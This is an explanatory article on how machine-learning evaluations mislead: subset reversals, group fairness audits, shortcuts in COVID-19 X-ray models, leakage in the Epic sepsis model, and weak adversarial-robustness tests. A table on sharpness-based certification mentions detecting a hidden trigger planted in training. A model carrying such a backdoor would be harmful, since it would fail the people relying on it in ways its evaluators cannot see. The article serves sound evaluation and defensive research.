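Over all 1,000 images, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. On the 300 unusual images, the models' order reverses, and a buyer who chose model C would get the worst of the three.

### How OODSelect finds a reversal

In practice, nobody has marked which images are unusual. Salaudeen and colleagues propose a method, OODSelect, that searches for them using only the record of which models got which examples right.

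1. The researchers train between 710 and 4,200 models on the familiar setting, varying the architecture, the starting weights and the training settings.
2. They measure each model's accuracy on held-out familiar data and record whether it classifies each shifted example correctly.
3. They give every shifted example *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and calculate each model's accuracy on the weighted examples.
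4. An optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise *r* + *λ*(*S* − Σ*s*ⱼ)², where *r* is the correlation across models between familiar accuracy and weighted accuracy. The second term keeps the size of the selection close to a target *S*, and *λ* sets how strictly.
5. They repeat the search for different values of *S*.

(Before calculating correlations, they transform the accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.)

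Salaudeen and colleagues run the search on 60% of the models, choose its settings using another 20%, and compute the reported correlations on the final 20%. They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset they report for each source of shifted data.

| Shifted data | Examples | Size of subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
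|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs, new location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
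| Everyday objects, new photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using it doesn't change their conclusions, but it is positive in two of the seven rows. At hospital 5, a smaller subset of 15,000 slides does reverse on both measures. The sketches provide little evidence, and the paper says its selection for them may not be informative.

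The chest X-rays and online comments provide the best evidence. When 30,000 X-rays (42% of the set) are selected, both correlations are −0.99. The abstract in the conference proceedings says that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of averaging, while another version of the paper says it "is often" one. The table fits the more cautious "can be" better.

MIT EECS reported a figure of up to 75% of patients, which matches the size the paper gives for the chest X-ray subset. But a correlation of −0.46 means that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to do worse on the subset, and the best model overall could still rank somewhat above the worst ones there.

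### Whether a search will always find something

A set of 71,433 X-rays has so many subsets that a model's results on some of them are bound to look bad. Kearns and colleagues point out that a critic could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Similarly, a program that chooses among thousands of examples could collect the ones that the better models happened to miss.

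The reversal persisted among models the search had never seen, which is the best evidence that the search did not just exploit accidental mistakes of the models it used. The reversal also persisted, though more weakly, when the two sets of models came from different architecture families. Random subsets behaved like the full data. For example, 55,000 randomly chosen X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84.

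Salaudeen and colleagues also checked whether the search had merely found difficult examples, by selecting the examples that the most models misclassified. Small selections gave a correlation of exactly zero, probably because every model got all of them wrong, leaving no differences between models to correlate. Larger selections are more informative. The 30,000 most misclassified X-rays gave a correlation of 0.26, against −0.99 for the 30,000 that OODSelect chose. Smaller sets of difficult X-rays showed some reversal, reaching −0.44 with 7,500.

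The study tested the pattern on held-out models but not on held-out examples, so it doesn't show that the pattern would recur in new patients. OODSelect also gives no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs to the subset. The subset's size can overstate how many images are affected. In the hypothetical example, adding 300 images that all three models classify correctly to the 300 unusual ones would raise their scores to 80%, 77.5% and 75%. The subset would double in size and the correlation would still be −1, but no more images would be affected. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore not an estimate of how many patients a better-scoring model would harm.

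Wrong labels could also cause a reversal, because a better model's correct answers would count as mistakes. But Salaudeen and colleagues tested general models that match images with text, which they had not trained on the familiar data. Among these models, those that did better on the familiar data also did better on the selected examples, with correlations of at least 0.62. That would be surprising if most of the labels were wrong, though the models may have seen some of these public datasets before.

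It would help most to know what the selected examples have in common, but this is often unclear. The selected wildlife photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones show animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. The selected X-rays differ only modestly from the full set in sex, race and some medical conditions. For example, one category of lung-lining conditions appears in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. The team also asked AI models to describe the selections, but the results were unreliable and included "extreme weather conditions" as a suggestion for the sketches.

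### The cost of splitting the test set

An evaluator could report each group's score separately, but each score would then be based on fewer test cases. A group with 40 test cases and a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 45% to 75%.

| Test cases in group | Margin at 60% accuracy (points) | Margin at 90% accuracy (points) |
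|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Groups shrink quickly when attributes are combined. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and three regions make 120 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 averages 83 people per combination. If 15% of them are ill, the true positive rate for a typical group is estimated from about 12 patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had this problem with a model that detected 98% of 643 hip fractures. It found 90% of the subtle ones, but there were only 38 of those, so the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points.

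Testing all 120 groups at the usual 5% threshold would also produce about six false alarms, even if the model were equally accurate for every group. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a group of 83 people and an accuracy of 90%, a gap then has to reach about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant, instead of 6.5. The auditor raises fewer false alarms but misses more real failures.

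Reporting only the worst group's score tends to underestimate the model's accuracy for that group, which is the opposite of the bias from choosing the model with the best score. If a model is 90% accurate for each of 20 groups and an auditor tests 40 people from each, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 80% on average.

### Gaps that change when the model is retrained

A larger test set gives a more precise score for one model, but training is partly random. Two models trained by the same method on slightly different samples of the same records can disagree about many people. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024), a doctoral thesis on reliable measurement in machine learning, examines how this variation affects conclusions about fairness.

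Suppose a training method produces models with an average false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups. The rate typically varies between training runs by one percentage point in the larger group and three in the smaller. About one model in nine will then have a gap of more than five points between the groups, and the smaller group will have the higher rate in about half of those models. An auditor who tested one of these on a million cases would be right that the model has a gap, but wrong to conclude that the method systematically disadvantages the smaller group.

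Retraining the model many times would show where the gap comes from. A gap that keeps its direction comes from the method or the data, while one that repeatedly changes direction comes from the variation between models. Cooper also measures this variation for each person using self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different resamples of the data give that person the same answer. If 55 of 100 models flag a defendant and 45 don't, the probability that two of them agree is about 50%, so the decision depends largely on which model the court happens to use. If 99 flag the defendant, the probability is 98%.

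The gap can still harm people, because they face the one model an organisation uses, not the average of all the models it could have trained. Greater variation in one group is also a concern, because more of the decisions about that group are then arbitrary. Cooper's remedy is to combine many models and give no answer when they disagree too much, so someone must decide those cases another way.

### When a gap calls for action

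*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding how to respond to a measured gap. The rule uses the size of the gap, the estimated probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the group. It selects one of four responses: correct the model, collect more data, keep monitoring, or take no action for now. The amount of evidence required depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting.

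A 12-point gap in the true positive rate may be measured on only 30 sick patients in the smaller group. The margin of error is then about 17 points, so collecting more data makes sense. A six-point gap measured on 3,000 sick patients has a margin of error of less than two points, so it is a better reason to change the model.

In simulations, the rule reduced the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone, with fewer false alarms and missed problems. The size of that reduction depends on the loss assigned to each kind of mistake. On real data, nobody knows which response was correct, so Fan and Wang check whether recommendations stay the same when they resample the test set. They state that a stable recommendation isn't necessarily morally or legally correct.

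A rule like this could also leave small groups unprotected. A wide interval that includes zero is compatible with no gap and with a very large one. An organisation that never collects the extra data can therefore keep using a model that fails a small group while truthfully reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

### Reporting and searching by group

The simplest remedy is disaggregated reporting, which means publishing a score for each group alongside the average, ideally with the number of cases and an uncertainty interval. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to define relevant subsets of the test data by characteristics such as medical features, demographics and scanner type. It describes performance on subsets as an important requirement for clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration.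 The choice of metric still matters. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (2026) warns that the AUC doesn't show whether groups have equal error rates at the threshold doctors use.

A table of group scores may also point to the wrong cause, because attributes overlap. If older patients more often have a type of tumour that is hard to see, a model can look biased against them when the tumour type explains the errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, adjusted for such overlaps. It found that a model was still more likely to miss an abnormality when the tissue structure was distorted, but that race had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

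All this works only if someone has recorded the attribute. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have. Automatic subgroup search tries to solve this problem by grouping similar cases without recorded attributes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to sort test cases into two to five groups, based on the numbers a model computes just before its final answer. They then looked for two clusters with very different error rates. For collapsed lungs, 84% of the low-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster. A doctor looking at the two clusters would have a good chance of noticing the drains.

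On the bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the known groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason why such searches can fail. Training encourages a network to discard details irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a scanner produced the image, so clusters built from the network's internal values may not reflect those details. Groups found by a search also need confirmation on fresh data, because the search tends to pick groups that scored badly by chance. An evaluator can search one half of the test set and score the resulting groups on the other half, if a rule or a person can identify their members there.

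When the attributes are recorded but have too many combinations to list, an auditor can use machine learning to search for the worst one. If any subset of 18 yes-or-no attributes can define a group, there are 262,144 possible groups. For false positives, the method of Kearns and colleagues is essentially as follows.

1. The auditor takes only the people whom the classifier should not have flagged.
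2. A second model learns to predict, from protected attributes alone, which of them the classifier flagged anyway.
3. If it predicts better than a constant guess would, the people it picks out form a group with an unusual false positive rate.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this kind of audit is as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method is likely to work every time. Ordinary learning algorithms often succeed in practice, but an audit that finds no unfairly treated group doesn't prove the classifier is fair. Kearns and colleagues also turn the audit into a training method. One algorithm finds the worst-treated group, another adjusts the classifier, and the two steps repeat. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the method approximately equalised false positive rates across every group that a weighted combination of 18 attributes could define.

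Another approach compares each person with the most similar people in the data instead of using groups. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that small changes in the data can alter who counts as similar, which can change the audit's result even though the model's predictions stay the same.

Kearns and colleagues make it statistically possible to audit thousands of overlapping groups partly by limiting what counts as a violation. They exclude arbitrary collections of people and multiply each group's gap from the average by its share of the population. Under a limit of 0.02, a classifier could select members of a group that makes up 5% of the population 35 percentage points less often than average and still pass, because 0.05 × 0.35 is 0.0175. To protect that group, an auditor has to set a lower limit, which requires more test data to enforce.

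## Test data that share the flaws of the training data

Even precise scores for every group apply only to people like those in the test set. Test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so any peculiarity of that collection appears in both. A model that relies on the peculiarity can do as well in testing as it did in training, then fail on data collected elsewhere.

### Why a held-out test can't expose a shortcut

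Suppose a hospital has 2,000 chest X-rays, half from patients with pneumonia. A developer trains three models on 1,000 of the images and tests them on the other 1,000. Most of the pneumonia patients were too ill to stand, so staff X-rayed them lying down, with a portable scanner that prints a letter in the corner of the image. At a second hospital, staff X-ray every patient standing up, with a single scanner. Each of the three models relies on a single clue.

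| Clue | Accuracy, first hospital's test | Accuracy, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in the corner | 95% | 50% |
| Patient's position | 90% | 50% |
| Shadow on the lung | 90% | 90% |

Researchers often call a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, such as the letter or the position, a shortcut. The letter matches the diagnosis in 95% of both the training and test images, because both sets come from the same hospital. The letter model therefore scores higher than the lung model on the test, and a million more images from that hospital would not change the order. At the second hospital the letter never varies, so the letter model gives every patient the same diagnosis and is right half the time.

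*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists real examples of shortcuts, including pen marks on photographs of skin lesions and the position of patients in COVID-19 scans. Its own experiments on two public chest X-ray datasets confirm the chest drain problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

A model can rely on the letter even when the lung shadow predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) demonstrate this kind of failure in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They trained a simple classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and gave it one extra input that acted like a background colour. The digits alone were enough to separate the two classes. In training, the colour matched the class more often than not, and in testing it always matched the wrong class. The more closely colour and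 class matched in training, the lower the test accuracy. The paper traces such failures to two imbalances that the correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical.

A calculation with two inputs shows how an imbalance in numbers can have this effect. Let a cow be +1 and a camel −1. The first input is the animal's shape, which always equals the label, and the second is the background, which equals the label in 90% of photographs. A common training method starts with both weights at zero. Its first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of input × label, which is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for background. The classifier then gives the background 80% as much weight as the shape, although the shape is always right. Further training would slowly reduce the background's share, but some would remain when developers stopped training.

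### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup by combining 408 positive images, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from one US hospital. They then trained neural networks of a type the earlier groups had used.

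The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. (If performance means AUC above 0.5, the level of guessing, losing half would take a perfect model from 1.0 to 0.75.) Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images and badly on the other dataset. This surprised the team, because one group of researchers had published both the positive and negative Spanish images, all from one region.

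DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on images from new hospitals. The positive images from scientific papers might have shown clearer signs of disease than the Spanish ones, but the drop remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the team's computer science department, the Allen School (2021), that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research.

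### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a test includes information that the model will not have in use. The simplest kind comes from near-duplicates. One type of eye scan produces a stack of thin slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. If a developer divides the slices at random between the training and test sets, many test slices will have a near-copy in the training set. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) cites a study in which this inflated accuracy by up to 30% compared with keeping each patient's slices in the same set. It also cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that documented leakage in 294 papers. A language model trained on a benchmark's questions has a similar advantage.

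Leakage can also occur when test data include information that would not yet exist when the model is used. For example, a hospital record compiled after a patient goes home contains what the doctors suspected and what they did about it. If a developer tests a model on such records without accounting for when each entry was made, the model can score well by repeating the doctors' own conclusions.

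### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that repeatedly gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside validation at the University of Michigan, published in 2021, found 0.63. Across several outside validations, the AUC has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

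The lowest of those figures comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). They tested whether the model warned doctors of anything they had not already noticed, using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. They gave each stay the highest score the model had produced before a cut-off, and ran the evaluation with three different cut-offs. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6.

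| Predictions counted | AUC | Precision of alerts | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

With the earliest cut-off, 5% of alerts were right, which is no better than picking patients at random, because about 5% of all patients had sepsis. The second row uses the usual method of evaluation, which excludes every prediction made after the patient met the definition. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed one of the orders before then. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could still rise because a doctor had started treatment.

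The 0.87 figure correctly describes how well the scores had separated patients by the time they went home, but it is poor evidence that the model gives early warning, which is what hospitals wanted it for. The check was possible before the model went into use, because it needed only the times of orders and scores, which hospitals already recorded.

The 0.47 is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. In nearly half of the cases, the first order was a lactate test, which a doctor may order without suspecting sepsis. The cut-off also leaves the model less time to score patients with sepsis. Half of them met the criteria within five hours, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. Since the study used each patient's highest score, patients who stayed longer had more chances to get a high one.

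Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each tuned it. They compared its predictions with both the criteria for sepsis and the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. To measure precision, they set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases.

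| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medicines given to the patient among the new version's inputs, so treatment could still leak into its scores. But the new version's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the team counted only predictions made before clinicians acted.

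The last row of the table shows one weakness. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, a threshold that flags 60% of the remaining cases flags only about 42% of all cases, including those left out. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

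The labels also limit the study, because its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed therefore counts as not having it. The definition also doesn't mark the time when help is most useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions drawn from eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met this definition.

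By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Equal scores, different models

In the pneumonia example, the position model and the lung model both score 90%. A developer who sees only the scores has no reason to prefer either, and chance may decide which one training produces. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) described this problem, called underspecification, in which many models can do about equally well on a test but differ internally or in how they behave later.

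The two models' answers do reveal a difference when compared image by image. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the images and both are wrong on 1%, so they disagree on the other 18%. Cooper's self-consistency likewise compares the answers of retrained models person by person.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, develops this idea for models whose outputs people treat as measurements, such as a program that infers temperature from other sensors. A measurement is stable if all the models that a training procedure could acceptably have produced give about the same value for the same observation. In simplified form,

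*m*₁(*o*, *c*) ≈ *m*₂(*o*, *c*)

for every pair of acceptable models *m*₁ and *m*₂, every observation *o*, and every context *c* in which the quantity keeps its meaning. A test of robustness keeps the model fixed and varies the input. A test of stability keeps the input fixed and varies the model.

Žliobaitė's case study uses two linear models to estimate temperature from a public dataset of air-quality readings. Both models use two measures of humidity, and each also uses two chemical sensors that the other doesn't. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60% of the readings, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the rest. The models had similar errors, calibration and responses to added noise. But the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature, so an estimate depended partly on which model produced it.

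This is one pair of models, built to rely on different sensors. If *T* is the true temperature, the difference between the estimates *A* and *B* is

*A* − *B* = (*A* − *T*) − (*B* − *T*).

If the average difference between two models' predictions changes with temperature, *T*, then at least one model's average error must change with *T* too. An evaluator who measured the temperature could have found this by checking each model's errors at different temperatures. Comparing models is more useful when no true value is available, but then it can't show which model is wrong. As with labels checked by similar models, agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are accurate.

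### Changing one factor at a time

A more direct way to find a shortcut is to change the suspected clue and keep everything else the same. DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

The team then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. In the example they report, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image. To test whether editing alone caused the changes, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds more than the letter did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where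 they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

An evaluator can also test a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that respond to a single property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a model can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals.

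Tests like these provide strong evidence about the factor they change, but none about other factors. Saliency maps can suggest other factors to test, though a highlighted lung could mean that the model relies on signs of disease or on the image's brightness.

### Shuffling the labels

Wadduwage and colleagues propose a check for datasets with many images from few sources, such as thousands of pictures of bacteria from ten strains. A model might learn to recognise each strain and remember its label, without learning anything that applies to an eleventh strain.

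1. The evaluator trains and tests the model on the real labels and records its accuracy.
2. The evaluator shuffles the labels among the strains, so that all images of one strain still share a label, and trains and tests again.
3. After repeating this for many shuffles, or for all possible ones, the evaluator calculates *p*, the share of shuffles with accuracy at least as high as the real labels gave.

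If *p* is large, the model does about as well with meaningless labels, so its accuracy is no evidence that it has learned what the real labels mean. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, a network separated 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 98.5% accuracy, but *p* was about 0.9 because any other division of the ten digits into two groups of five was about as easy to learn. When the researchers rotated the digits in one group by about 10 degrees, *p* fell to 0.008.

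A network predicted antibiotic resistance from microscope images of ten bacterial strains with 72% accuracy, but *p* was 0.31. In another task, separating resistant from susceptible *Staphylococcus aureus* by the light that the bacteria scatter, accuracy reached 80% with a *p* of 0.8. That task had only five strains, two of one kind and three of the other. There are ten ways to assign those labels, so *p* can't fall below 0.1, and the result could not have met the usual 0.05 threshold even if the signal were real.

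A small *p* doesn't rule out a shortcut. The rotation in the digit experiment was an artificial cue, and it still produced a small *p*. The COVID-19 models could also pass the check, because the style of lettering matched the true labels and would not match shuffled ones. The check is better at detecting models that memorise their sources than models that rely on a difference between two groups of sources. Holding out whole strains or patients for testing is a simpler way to guard against memorising, if there are enough of them.

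### Telling sound models from faulty ones

Some researchers look for signs of trouble in the model itself. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the training data. If a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, the model is "sharp", and sharp models tend to do worse on new data. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, argue that one measurement of sharpness can miss problems, so they take several while nudging the weights. At each step *t*, they draw a small random batch of training examples, measure the sharpness *s*ₜ and the loss *L*ₜ on it, and adjust the weights slightly. The model's score is

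standard deviation of log(*s*ₜ² / *L*ₜ) over the steps,

and a high score means that the model is unstable.

Across 1,152 image classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.90 with the gap between test loss and training loss, depending on the batch size. Older measures of sharpness had correlations of 0.58 to 0.64. The team also built five pairs of models, each with one sound model and one faulty model that had nearly equal accuracy on the data an evaluator would normally check.

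| Fault | Faulty model's score ÷ sound model's | Same ratio, older measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of training labels wrong | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Coloured square that gives away the label | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Hidden trigger planted in training | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| Loses accuracy when compressed | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Worse model, but only 100 test images | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The second row is the closest to the COVID-19 case. The team put the square in about half of the training images, with a colour that depended on the label. The new score showed a clear difference between the two models that did not appear at all in test accuracy.

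But Tan and colleagues calculated the scores on clean training images, without the squares. Researchers whose positive images all come from one source have no clean version. Each row also compares only one pair, and an evaluator with a single model needs a threshold rather than a ratio. Tan and colleagues accept that no score based on the model and its training data can catch every fault, because some faults are unrelated to those data.

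### Testing at other sites

External validation, which means testing on data from places that did not supply the training data, exposed the failures of both the COVID-19 models and the first Epic model. It can detect a shortcut that fails at the new site, but some shortcuts work at many sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at the old and new hospitals, a model that relies on sex will look better than guessing at both. The team concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, even though the models had kept half of that performance on external data. Salaudeen and colleagues found that an external average can also hide subsets on which better-scoring models do worse.

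Testing a model at more hospital systems lowers the chance that it will do worse at a new one than at any of those tested, but the chance falls slowly. Suppose a hospital system is about to adopt the new Epic model, and that this system and the four in Wong and colleagues' study are all random draws from the same population. Each of the five is then equally likely to have the lowest AUC, so there is a one in five chance that the model will do worse at the new system than at all four tested ones. With 19 tested systems, the chance would still be one in twenty. Real hospital systems are not random draws, since those that take part in research may differ from those that don't.

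Each health system tuned the model on its own patients, so it is slightly misleading to describe the study as a test of one product at several sites. The study tested four versions, and the next hospital will have a fifth. The thresholds in the study ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. The best time to do this is before staff see any alerts, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. A hospital can avoid this by calculating scores for a few months without showing them to staff, and comparing them with what happens to its patients. The result will apply to those patients under the care they received in those months.

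## Robustness tests too weak to find the worst case

Unlike patients at a new hospital, spammers and malware writers try to make a model fail, and they can keep altering a message or a program until the detector lets it through. To test how well a model withstands them, an evaluator must also search for harmful alterations. An evaluator who searches badly will find few of them and report that the model is robust, even if it isn't.

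### A ceiling from attacks and a floor from proofs

Much of the research on altered inputs uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the usual rule lets an opponent change every number by up to 8. If *A*(*x*ᵢ) is the set of allowed versions of image *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ is its label and *f* is the model, then

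robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min 1[*f*(*x*′) = *y*ᵢ], with the minimum taken over every *x*′ in *A*(*x*ᵢ).

The term 1[…] equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an image counts as a failure if the model gets even one allowed version of it wrong. One photograph can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions, far too many to check. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this worst case with average performance, which an evaluator can often estimate from a few hundred random examples.

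Evaluators test robustness with an attack, a program that searches for an allowed change to an image that makes the model answer wrongly. If the attack finds one, the image is not robust. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the attack missed it, so the share of images that survive an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound, because each one proves that no allowed change to an image alters the model's answer. An image without a certificate may still be robust, since the method of proof may be too crude to show it.

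Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 images.

| Test | Result | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 10 images fail | At most 90% |
| Stronger attack | 45 images fail | At most 55% |
| Certificate | 40 correct answers proved safe | At least 40% |

The true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%, because 15 images remain undecided. A company that required 80% and ran only the weak attack would release a model at least 25 points below its standard. Testing more images would not help, because the attack would keep missing the same kind of failure.

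*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy, so an evaluator who finds that it is must have made an error in one of the two bounds.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attacks, gives a proved lower bound on accuracy under attack for only one of its 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. For the rest, it gives just an upper bound. The exception is a small network with a lower bound of 32.24% and an upper bound of 32.64%, which leaves 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

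### Defences that disabled the test

Most attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each number in the image would affect the model's error. The attack changes the image a little in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A defence, which is a change to a model meant to help it resist altered inputs, can disrupt this calculation without removing any of the wrong answers.

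If a defence rounds every number in the image before classifying it, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack cannot use it to decide how to change the image. A slightly larger change could still alter the answer. Randomness can also hinder the attack, because the gradient for one random draw may be misleading for the next. A very long chain of calculations can do the same by making the gradient almost zero or enormous.

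In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested all nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust against an opponent with full knowledge of the model but had no proof of it. Seven of the nine had hidden or distorted gradients. They defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, using attacks that worked around the gradient problem and kept to the limits each paper had set.

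| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as reported | On re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser encoding of pixel values, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Nudging each image towards a more typical one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding images from clean patches, and similar changes | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |

(ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, with 1,000 classes.)

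Adversarial training, which trains a model on images that an attack has altered, was one of the two approaches whose claims held up. On its own, it kept 47% accuracy in the re-test. Adding the coarser encoding raised the reported score to 80% but lowered accuracy in the re-test to 30%, so the model with the higher published score was the weaker one.

That paper's own results suggested that its robustness test was too weak. An attack with full access to the defended model left the model's accuracy at 80%, while images altered to fool a different model cut it to 67%. The attack with more information should have lowered accuracy more.

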